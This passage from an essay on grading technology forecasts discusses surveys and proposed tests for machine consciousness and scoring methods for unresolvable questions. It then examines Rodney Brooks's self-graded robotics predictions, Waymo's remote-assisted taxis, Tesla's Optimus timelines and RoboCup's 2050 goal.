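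Caviola and Saad warn that their participants probably take digital minds more seriously than most experts do. Many had links to communities where the subject is popular, such as effective altruism and the forum LessWrong. The median probability given for a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both digital-minds researchers and AI researchers and policy experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so their median could easily have been different, but their job is to predict the future accurately, and they were much more doubtful than the specialists.

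The median participant gave a 4.5% chance of a digital mind by 2025, one of the dates in the table and one that has already passed. The forecast's Brier score is an excellent 0.002 if no digital mind existed by the end of that year, and a terrible 0.91 if one did. Nobody can say for certain which score is correct, although nearly everyone would bet that no digital mind existed.

Some participants suspected that people keep raising the standard for machine consciousness. Before large language models, they said, people expected conscious machines to come before AGI, and now most expect the opposite. That could be a reasonable response to very capable systems that show no clear sign of feeling anything. It could also mean that whenever a machine does something new, people decide that consciousness must require something else. Caviola and Saad think it is easier to raise the standard for consciousness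 than for AGI, because people define AGI by a list of human tasks and machines can do a growing share of them.

### Four possible tests and one prediction

Written resolution criteria could keep the standard from changing. People have proposed or implied four kinds, and each measures something different.

One approach to assessing machine consciousness uses scientific theories. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2023 by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues, derives 14 "indicator properties" that an engineer could look for in a machine from several leading theories of human consciousness. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. The matching indicators include a workspace with limited capacity and a mechanism that makes its contents available to the rest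 of the system. Higher-order theories hold that a conscious mind represents its own mental states, so another indicator is a system's ability to monitor which of its own perceptions are reliable.

Butlin and his co-authors concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. A machine with more of the 14 indicators is a better candidate, but they did not set a pass mark, and nobody has established one. The method also assumes computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. If that is false, a machine could have all 14 and not be conscious. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought it probably is false, or that consciousness may require living tissue.

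A vote of experts would avoid the need to choose a theory, but someone would have to decide which experts get a vote. Both groups in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues gave the most weight to technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and AI ethicists. These professions could easily disagree, and a vote would show only what the voters believed.

Public belief in machine consciousness is easier to measure than machine consciousness itself, and it matters politically whether or not the public is right. But it also responds to things that have little to do with consciousness. Participants expected people to see minds in friendly, expressive machines, and to deny that machines have minds when admitting it would be expensive.

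Legal status is the easiest to verify, because a government either grants it or does not. The BT timeline placed both a basic grant of rights to an "electronic life form" and an AI member of parliament in 2016–2020. No parliament had an AI member by the end of 2020. But in October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia. The announcement did not rest on any finding that Sophia could feel. Legal personhood does not require the ability to feel either, since companies have long had it.

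Suppose Pearson had said that a computer *would*, not *could*, be conscious by the end of 2025. Here is how that prediction fares under different rules, using the nearest available evidence for each.

| Rule | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A system has enough of the 14 indicators | No strong candidate in 2023, and no agreed number that would be enough | Undecided |
| Most AI researchers think that a conscious system probably exists | The median researcher gave it a 1% chance in 2024 | Wrong |
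| Most of the public thinks that a conscious system probably exists | The median US adult gave it a 5% chance in 2024 | Wrong |
| Most of the public thinks that a chatbot might have some experience | About two thirds of a US sample said so of ChatGPT | Right |
| A government gives a machine a legal status normally reserved for people | Saudi Arabia's announcement about Sophia in 2017 | Right, if the announcement counts |

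Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published the evidence on ChatGPT in 2024. Their evidence seems to contradict the row above, but someone who thinks there is a small chance that ChatGPT feels something can answer yes to one question and no to the other.

All five rules apply to the same machines, and none of the verdicts depends on a new discovery about them. If Pearson had named a rule in advance, he would have been right or wrong under that rule, and his critics could usefully have objected that it was a poor measure of consciousness. Because he named none, he and his critics can each choose a rule afterwards.

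A better test may never come. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely people would be to recognise a conscious AI if someone built one, the median answer in both groups was 60%. If a researcher thinks that there is a 70% chance of a conscious AI by 2100 and a 60% chance that people would recognise it, then the chance of a recognised one is only

0.70 × 0.60 = 42%

In the other 28%, the forecast is true but nobody knows it. A grader who counts every unrecognised case as a failure would find the researcher's 70% much too high, although it may be exactly right. The grader also cannot settle the matter by asking the machines, because their answers may be false. Caviola and Saad's participants gave median estimates that 14% of socially interactive systems would falsely claim to have experience and 11.5% of digital minds would falsely deny it.

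### The Koch–Chalmers bet

Two researchers have settled a bet about consciousness that had a deadline, though it concerned brains, not machines. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness, meaning a specific pattern of brain activity that accompanies an experience. Koch conceded and handed over the wine at a conference in New York in June 2023, as Mariana Lenharo reported in *Nature*.

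By then the field had some unusually good evidence. Supporters of two rival theories had agreed on a set of experiments and written down in advance what each theory predicted. The theories were global neuronal workspace theory, the brain-science version of the workspace idea, and integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a physical system's parts affect one another as a whole. Researchers who favoured neither side recorded brain activity in people looking at images. The results agreed with some predictions of each theory and contradicted others. For example, the researchers mostly failed to find the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, and they did not find the lasting synchrony that integrated information theory predicted between areas at the back of the brain.

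The bet ended because Koch agreed that no signature was clear yet, although neither side gave up its theory. He could have refused to concede by disputing the word "clear", since his side had some results in its favor. The bet was also about what scientists would have established by 2023, which anyone at the conference could judge, rather than about which beings are conscious. A forecaster of machine consciousness could similarly predict, for example, that the main scientific society for consciousness research will vote by 2040 that some machine is conscious.

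Koch then offered to bet again, with 2048 as the new deadline, and Chalmers accepted. If researchers find the signature in 2035, Koch will win the second bet, but he will still have lost the first because his original forecast came true 12 years late. His expected wait was 25 years in both 1998 and 2023.

Even if Koch wins his bet in 2048, the question of machine consciousness might remain open. Scientists look for the neural signature of consciousness by comparing people's brain activity with what those people report, and a computer has no neurons. To apply the signature to a computer, they would have to decide which features of the brain activity matter, and the two theories disagree about that. According to integrated information theory, an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness whatever program it runs, because consciousness depends on the physical hardware. Under workspace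 theories, the right program might be enough. The same computer could therefore be conscious under one theory and not the other, even if everybody agreed on how it works.

### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

Some researchers have tried to reward good forecasts on questions like these without waiting for an answer. They replace the missing outcome with something they can observe, usually other people's forecasts.

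Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad and colleagues proposed one such method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters and score each person by how close they come to the other group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to be well informed and to aim for the truth, your best guess at their median is usually your own best estimate, adjusted for anything you know that they might not.

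Karger and his co-authors tested this on questions whose answers soon became known. Forecasters rewarded for matching their peers were about as accurate as forecasters rewarded for matching events. In another study, they asked skilled forecasters how many COVID-19 deaths different policies would lead to. Nobody can observe most of the answers, because a country goes through a pandemic only once, under one set of policies.

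The first result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to consciousness. On ordinary questions, skilled forecasters have learned from years of seeing whether they were right, so each has reason to expect the others to be close to the truth. Nobody has received feedback on a forecast of machine consciousness, so participants can reliably learn only what other people think.

Caviola and Saad's survey shows how this could go wrong. They used a related method to decide part of the participants' pay, asking each person to predict the median answer of their own professional group. AI researchers and policy experts gave a median 50% chance of digital minds by 2040. Someone in that group who privately believed 15%, but had correctly guessed the group's median, would get the following squared errors under reciprocal scoring:

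Stating 15%: (0.15 − 0.50)² = 0.12

Stating 50%: (0.50 − 0.50)² = 0

The sceptic would therefore do best by hiding the disagreement. Caviola and Saad avoided this by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their guesses about their peers' forecasts. The answers also showed how well people knew their colleagues' views, which varied by profession. Philosophers and other academics guessed, on average, that their group's median was 33%, close to the actual 35%. AI researchers and policy experts guessed too low, at 32% when the median was 50%, while professional forecasters guessed too high, at 30% when it was 15%.

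Caviola and Saad also checked whether people who predicted their peers' answers well had different views about digital minds. Of roughly 50 comparisons, four were statistically significant, and none remained so after a correction for the number of tests. They add that some people might predict their peers' answers well because they can guess who was invited to take the survey. Knowing that many respondents are effective altruists, for example, would help someone predict the median answer without helping them predict whether a computer will ever feel pain.

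Prediction markets can do something similar. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen describe a market that never checks what happened. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market closes. When it does, the final forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome. The last few traders receive a fixed payment, and a trader who earlier stated q receives a payment that rises with

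r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

The trader does best by reporting the average value they expect for r. If all later traders report honestly, that average equals the trader's current belief, because the possible revisions of a reasonable forecast average out to its current value. So a trader who believes 20% should say 20%. The final forecaster has also seen everyone else's contributions, so the final forecast is a better substitute for the truth than a randomly chosen one.

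This is a mathematical result about ideal traders, not an experiment with real ones. It shows that honesty is very nearly the best policy for each trader if they expect the others to be honest and later traders bring useful information of their own. If everybody expects the final forecast to be 50% regardless of the evidence, the best policy is to state 50%. Traders in such a market might also settle on whatever number seems most fashionable.

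Some traders in a market on the two-hour Turing test might have real information about the outcome, such as having seen a machine do well in a trial. In a market on machine consciousness, traders can contribute arguments, brain research and facts about how a machine works. If all of these rest on a mistaken theory, the market will combine them efficiently and still give the wrong answer, just as a market of ideal traders in 1600 would presumably have agreed that the Sun went round the Earth.

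Consistency checks don't rely on other people's opinions. The grader asks a forecaster several logically related questions and looks for contradictions. For instance, a conscious machine by 2040 cannot be less likely than one by 2030. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit someone could make by betting against both answers. They tested AI forecasters on questions whose outcomes they could check, and found that the more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

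Two median answers in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues contradict each other. Among people asked for dates, the median US adult gave a conscious AI a 90% chance of existing by 2075. But the median chance that such an AI would never exist was 25%. Someone who held both views would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a conscious AI exists by 2075, and 25 cents for a ticket worth $1 if none ever exists. At most one ticket can pay out, so they would spend $1.15 and lose at least 15 cents.

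These are medians, so no single respondent need have believed both things. People asked to name years also could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues say may have made their dates too early. The other version, which gave the years and asked for probabilities, passes the check. On average, US adults gave a 58% chance by 2100 and a 37% chance of never, which leaves 5% for later centuries. This is a good reason to trust those answers more than the 2075 date.

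Consistency can't show that the 58% is right. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of a conscious machine by every date from 2030 to 2100 and a 99% chance of none ever is consistent, and so is one who gives 99% by every date and 1% for never. We could tell which forecaster is better only with evidence about which machines are conscious.

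## Android-like robots: partial success and changing definitions

A robot's abilities can be observed, unlike machine consciousness, but predictions of human-like robots are still hard to judge because the phrase covers many abilities. A robot like those in films would have to walk, use its hands, find its way around a cluttered home, hold a conversation, be safe to stand next to and be affordable. In 2026 machines could talk fluently, but no robot on sale had hands as good as a person's. The complete robot did not yet exist, although some of the abilities it needed did.

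The complete robot arrives only when its last part does. If each of those six abilities had a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, and the chances were independent, the chance of having all six by then would be

0.70⁶ = 12%

The chances are not independent, because better AI would help with several abilities at once. This makes the chance of achieving all of them higher than 12%, though it cannot exceed 70%. A forecaster who judges the chance of each ability correctly can still be far too confident about the full prediction.

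### Brooks's list of abilities

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and once ran MIT's AI laboratory, has kept one of the longest public records of dated predictions about robots. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He used three labels. "BY 2030" means something will happen by 2030, "NET 2030" means it will happen no earlier than 2030, and "NIML" means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

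In his 2018 list, Brooks predicted individual abilities and included no entry for a humanoid robot as such. The last column below is based on his comments in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

| Ability | Date given in 2018 | State at the start of 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with long-term context and no obvious patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Fluent, but without lasting memory |
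| Carrying a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Nothing demonstrated |
| Getting around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | Nothing demonstrated |
| Physical help for the elderly with several tasks | NET 2028 | Lab demos of single tasks |
| Dexterous hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Better suction grippers, slow progress on fingers |
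| An ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | No comment |
| Seeming as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | No comment |
| A real idea of its own existence, or of people's as a six-year-old understands it | NIML | No comment |

Some entries also separate the stages of a single ability because, as Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, research, publicity, large-scale use and economic change each move at their own speed. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. Almost forty years later, he says, Google's sister company Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 robot taxis in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. A forecaster who said in 1987 that self-driving cars would "arrive" by 2026 could be right or wrong, depending on which stage counts as arrival.

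Some entries are easier to grade than others. Anyone can check whether a parcel is inside the front door. The dog entry depends on how a robot "seems", so a survey could settle it, but Brooks's 2018 comment shows a problem with that approach. He wrote that many people thought such robots already existed, and that he disagreed. If many people did think so, some robot already seemed like a dog to them. The last entry requires a robot with a "real" idea of its own existence, which raises the same problem as machine consciousness.

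A no-earlier-than (NET) forecast such as "NET 2028" for an elder care robot can fail only if the robot arrives before 2028, but Brooks seems to treat some of his NET dates as rough estimates. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots as "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one. If those dates are taken literally, a lack of progress makes the predictions safer. His rules in Brooks (2019) allowed for this, since he said he might give a special colour to NET dates that had proved correct but whose events still hadn't happened years later.

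The prediction about hands is bolder because it gives both an earliest and a latest date. Brooks narrowed that window in 2025, when he predicted in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". If a pathetic hand can't count as dexterous, his two predictions together leave only 2037 to 2040 for a dexterous hand to appear. But he gives no test for "pathetic", and he says that dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic. A standard measure, such as how many small blocks a hand can move in a minute compared with a person's, would let a grader decide in 2036 without asking him.

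### Seven verdicts before their dates

In the summer of 2026, Brooks marked seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 as settled before any of those dates had passed. He wanted to retire his long tables, and these were the last open entries dated before 2030.

| Prediction | Date | His reason for deciding early |
|---|---|---|
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | BY 2026 | Both companies in the business had paused their flights |
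| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | The share in 2025 was below 8.5% |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027 | No city had considered it, except perhaps Singapore |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | NET 2027 | The next one was scheduled for 2027 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo expected to be in ten by the end of 2026 |
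| A robot that helps the elderly with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Robots in use that carry parcels inside the front door | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

He decided six of the seven in his own favour. On the first, he conceded that he had been too optimistic.

An early verdict is sound if the event needed an earlier step and the time for that step has run out. Brooks had also predicted that nobody would land cargo on Mars before 2026. The trip takes months and can start only when the planets are in the right positions, so anyone could have called that prediction correct some time before the end of 2025. The electric-car verdict is nearly as safe if "30% of sales" means a full year's sales. Suppose that electric cars made up 8.5% of sales in the first half of 2026, as they roughly did in 2025. To reach 30% for the year, their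 share in the second half would have to be

2 × 30% − 8.5% = 51.5%

Brooks describes the two robot verdicts as 18 months early, and they have a similar basis. Before the end of 2027, a company would have to invent a machine that can lift a frail person out of bed, make it reliable, show that it is safe and sell it. If no machine could reliably do the lifting in July 2026, a company is very unlikely to complete all these steps in the remaining 17 months.

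But a very unlikely outcome is still possible. The elder-care entry sets no minimum number of robots, so one machine in one nursing home might be enough. Brooks also relies on companies' public demonstrations and decides for himself which are plausible.

Brooks's other reason is that at least eight of the ten years he allowed had passed without visible progress. This is much weaker evidence than the shortage of time for testing and sales, because eight years without visible progress are poor evidence that the next two will be the same. In 2018 there was little sign that a machine would soon be able to chat fluently about almost anything, but ChatGPT did so less than five years later. Brooks admits that he had no idea language models would be the next big thing.

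Brooks's earliest verdict was on the Hyperloop. He had predicted that no regular service would run between two cities before 2050, and in January 2024 he marked this correct, 26 years early, because no operating company was still working on it. The lack of companies is good evidence that no service will open soon, but a new company could start in 2030 and have twenty years to build one, so his verdict is itself a second forecast.

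A simple way to handle such cases is to record the early verdict as a probability and leave the original question open. If Brooks thinks there is a 1% chance that an elder-care robot will be in use before 2028, his Brier score will be 0.0001 if none is and 0.98 if one is. Marking the prediction "correct" in 2026 gives him credit without the risk of a bad score. He has promised to mention each prediction again when its date comes up, which would let readers check the early verdict.

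### A forecaster who grades himself

Brooks deserves some credit for publishing his predictions, repeating them every year and admitting errors. But he grades them himself, and he is chief technology officer of Robust AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. In the post where he grades his predictions about driverless taxis, he contrasts the taxis, which have remote helpers, with his own company's robots, which he says "just work". Robust AI has republished his scorecard on its blog as *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*.

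He has a business reason to want investors to doubt humanoid robots. He has also learned a lot about robots from his companies. iRobot has put 55 million robots into homes, and Rethink Robotics sold thousands to factories. His account of what goes wrong in a real house is probably more reliable than his judgment of whether he was right.

Two of Brooks's verdicts are hard to reconcile. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and in January 2024 he marked this correct because of large language models. But language models are deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers. His verdict depends on a generous reading of "beyond deep learning", yet he reads "driverless" strictly when a generous reading would make him wrong.

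He also makes smaller mistakes. His summary of the 2026 spaceflight verdicts calls both correct, although he later concedes the one about weekly flights. The 2019 scorecard gives NET 2022 for the first limited driverless taxi service, but later scorecards give NET 2021. This is probably a copying error, but a one-year change could decide a close case.

Readers complained about this in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), an online discussion of one of his updates. An anonymous commenter wanted the predictions on an independent platform such as Metaculus. Another thought his standard for self-driving was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it.

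### Driverless taxis with remote helpers

The second complaint is about "hemming and hawing", a category Brooks (2025) introduced for things that look like an achievement he expected much later but differ from what companies had promised. His main example is a driverless taxi that can pick people up and drop them off anywhere within some part of a major US city. He had predicted this would happen no earlier than 2032. By January 2025, he wrote, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early.

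He still claims to have been right, because people help the cars. Waymo's staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to turn left instead of right. The company also pays gig workers for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

Brooks raised this objection before Waymo succeeded. In January 2019 he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". The dispute is about what "operating" means. A Waymo spokesman told the newspaper columnist Hiltzik that the car's own system is always in control. The car may prompt a person to choose between several paths, but "a human cannot tele-operate a Waymo vehicle". Brooks agrees that these helpers don't steer or brake. Waymo therefore meets the 2019 definition if operating a car means driving it, but not if it includes telling the car what to do.

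A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that the help matters. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the helpers fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Nobody outside the company knows how often the cars need help on an ordinary day. Brooks cited reports of once every mile or two, while the commenter who found his standard ambiguous had heard that the cars went more than 100 miles between requests. A limit chosen in 2018, such as one request per 1,000 miles, would have made the disagreement a question of fact.

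Brooks has a better defence that doesn't depend on how driving is defined. His original prediction requires "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points, but Waymo's cars often choose where to stop. One recently left him somewhere other than his house even after he spent 20 minutes on the line with customer support. But human taxi drivers can't always stop at the door either, and Brooks didn't specify how close the car must get.

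### Relaxing a definition afterwards

Brooks relaxed the definition for his prediction about 50 cities. He now accepts taxis with remote helpers, though not ones with a safety driver in a front seat. This makes the milestone easier to reach, so his no-earlier-than prediction is more likely to be wrong. He still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to 50 in a single year to prove him wrong.

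Loosening a definition in a way that could count against your own prediction is a good test of a verdict, because if the verdict stays the same, nobody needs to argue about which definition is correct. But the looser definition doesn't hurt Brooks's score here. If he also applied it to his 2032 prediction, he would have been eight years too pessimistic, unless the problem with stopping places rules that out. A grader should apply a new rule to every prediction that uses the same word.

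Relaxing definitions can be reasonable, because people who wrote criteria in 2018 could not foresee every form a technology would take, and a literal reading can miss what they cared about. For example, a passenger who wants to get home without a driver in the car can now do so, even if a person sometimes helps the car remotely. Insisting on the original wording can also reduce a useful forecast to a dispute over a detail that nobody thought important at the time.

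One objection to relaxing the definition is that whoever does so already knows the result. The cost of the helpers also matters, because the original promise was that taxis would become far cheaper without drivers to pay. And several small relaxations can add up to a different milestone. When Brooks predicted that no flying car would be on sale before 2036, he meant a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly. Companies now use the term for electric helicopters without wheels. In 2026 the head of one such company told him it had sold six single-seaters at $4 million each. If these count as flying cars, a rich American can already buy one and Brooks was ten years too pessimistic, but he may well be right about the kind of vehicle he meant.

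Brooks expects the same to happen to humanoid robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that there will be plenty of them within fifteen years, but that they will look like neither today's humanoids nor people. He thinks they will have wheels for feet, one to three arms and often simple grippers instead of hands, and that people will still call them humanoid. A prediction of "millions of humanoid robots by 2040" could then come true in name even if the robots were not the kind the forecaster meant.

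If a robot with an upper body and no legs counts as a humanoid, the milestone was reached years before the current excitement, because such robots were already doing paid work. Rethink Robotics sold two of them, Baxter and Sawyer, from 2012 to 2018. One Sawyer worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025 and logged 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break.

The safest policy is to grade a prediction by its original wording and record any new meaning as a separate entry with its own date. For driverless taxis, the record could show 2024 for service with remote helpers and "not yet" for service without them, and readers could use whichever entry they care about. This would record partial success without counting the original prediction as fulfilled.

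### What humanoid robot makers promised

The optimists' dates are mostly much earlier than Brooks's. In July 2024 Elon Musk wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots in low production for its own use in 2025 and, "hopefully", in high production for other companies in 2026. In October 2026 he moved the first deliveries of the robot, Optimus, to late 2027. According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), the obstacles are hands, durability and AI, and XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same ones.

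The forecast could already be called a miss when Musk did this, although its 2026 deadline was more than two months away. Only Tesla could have delivered the robots, and its chief executive had said it wouldn't. Musk's use of "hopefully" makes it hard to tell how confident he was, as "could" did for Pearson.

Tesla reached one part of the goal in 2026. It announced on 21 October that its first production-quality robots had come off a line in Fremont, California. Ámbito's *No es un auto eléctrico* (2026) ("It's not an electric car") points out that starting production doesn't mean the robots are ready to sell or can do complex tasks by themselves. Tesla had not published a price or the number of robots built, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026). The claim that Tesla is mass-producing humanoid robots may therefore describe a handful of machines or several hundred.

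| Step for Optimus | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First production-quality robots | Done, number unknown |
| Video of tasks that nobody programmed in advance | Promised in October for "a month or two" later |
| Delivery to outside companies | Expected around the end of 2027 |
| 20,000 robots a week | "At least a year" away, according to Musk in October |
| Work in ordinary homes | A long-term aim |

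Reporters sometimes dropped Musk's qualifications. He said reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year, perhaps a little more, which is closer to an earliest date than a deadline. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reported this as an aim to reach that rate by the end of 2027. In December, EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reported the fourth quarter of 2027 for "large-scale production", which can't be graded unless it is defined by a number.

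Some of the remaining problems are also easier to predict than others. The Russian site iXBT mentions unsolved problems with the robot's hands, a limited supply of magnets from China and about 10,000 parts that Tesla still has to get right (*Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), "Tesla has started series production of Optimus humanoid robots in California"). As a car company, Tesla has experience with supply chains and parts, but nobody has finished a robot hand as good as a human one, so the date can't be more reliable than Tesla's guess about how long the hand will take.

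Another maker's chief executive, whom Brooks quotes without naming, expects humanoid robots in 10% of US households by 2030. With roughly 130 million households, that would take 13 million robots. Tesla's Fremont line has a planned capacity of one million a year. If it ran at full capacity from the start of 2028 to the end of 2030, and every robot went to an American home, it would supply three million, less than a quarter of the number needed. The prediction is still pending, but a check like this can make failure look very likely years before the deadline.

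Brooks has called the idea of humanoid all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. In January 2026 he listed what he thought the robots still couldn't do, such as recharge themselves or get up after a fall. The list was too sweeping in places, since the Chinese company UBTech had shown a humanoid changing its own battery in 2025. His points about hands and remote control have held up better. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot in October 2025, it said a remote worker could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

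Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its humanoid Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 boxes in a warehouse in Georgia. A prediction that humanoid robots would do useful work in warehouses by 2026 would therefore have come true, but humanoid robots that can do most of what a person can do are still far off. Moving boxes between fixed points on a flat floor uses few of the abilities on Brooks's list, so this success is weak evidence about when robots will be able to climb stairs, work in unfamiliar kitchens or help frail people.

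### Football against the world champions in 2050

RoboCup, an international competition for football-playing robots, has had a much clearer goal since the 1990s. By the middle of the century, a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots should beat the winners of the most recent World Cup under FIFA's official rules. People usually take the deadline to be 2050, the year Brooks's "lifetime" ends.

This goal avoids several of the ambiguities that make other predictions hard to judge. The opponent is easy to identify, the score decides who has won, and "fully autonomous" rules out remote human help. The organisers can also check progress each year as robots play on larger pitches, in bigger teams and eventually against people. The robots still have a long way to go. At a three-a-side tournament for autonomous humanoids in Beijing in June 2025, staff carried two of the robots off on stretchers.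 That is weak evidence about whether robots will reach the goal by 2050, since someone who expects success only in the 2040s would also have expected them to fall over in 2025.

Even this test leaves room for definitions to change. If the robots can run twice as fast as any person, they might win without playing well, and critics would say that this wasn't football. If they must match human weight and speed, someone has to set the limits. The human champions would also have to agree to play, and Brooks doubts that walking humanoids will be safe near people without new kinds of mechanical design. If the champions refused because a tackle could break a leg, the match might never take place, even if the robots were good enough to win.

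A victory would show that robots can run, balance, see and cooperate at the highest level, and that people can safely share a pitch with them. It would show little about how well robots use their hands, since only the goalkeeper uses them much, and nothing about their price or ability to do housework. A forecaster who predicts "human-like robots by 2050" should therefore not get full credit if the robots win, or be judged entirely wrong if they lose.

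RoboCup's founders set a goal to encourage research and gave no probability of reaching it, so a defeat for the robots in 2050 wouldn't show that the founders had forecast badly. Grading the goal as a forecast would require a probability, limits on the robots' weight and speed, and a rule for what happens if the champions decline to play.
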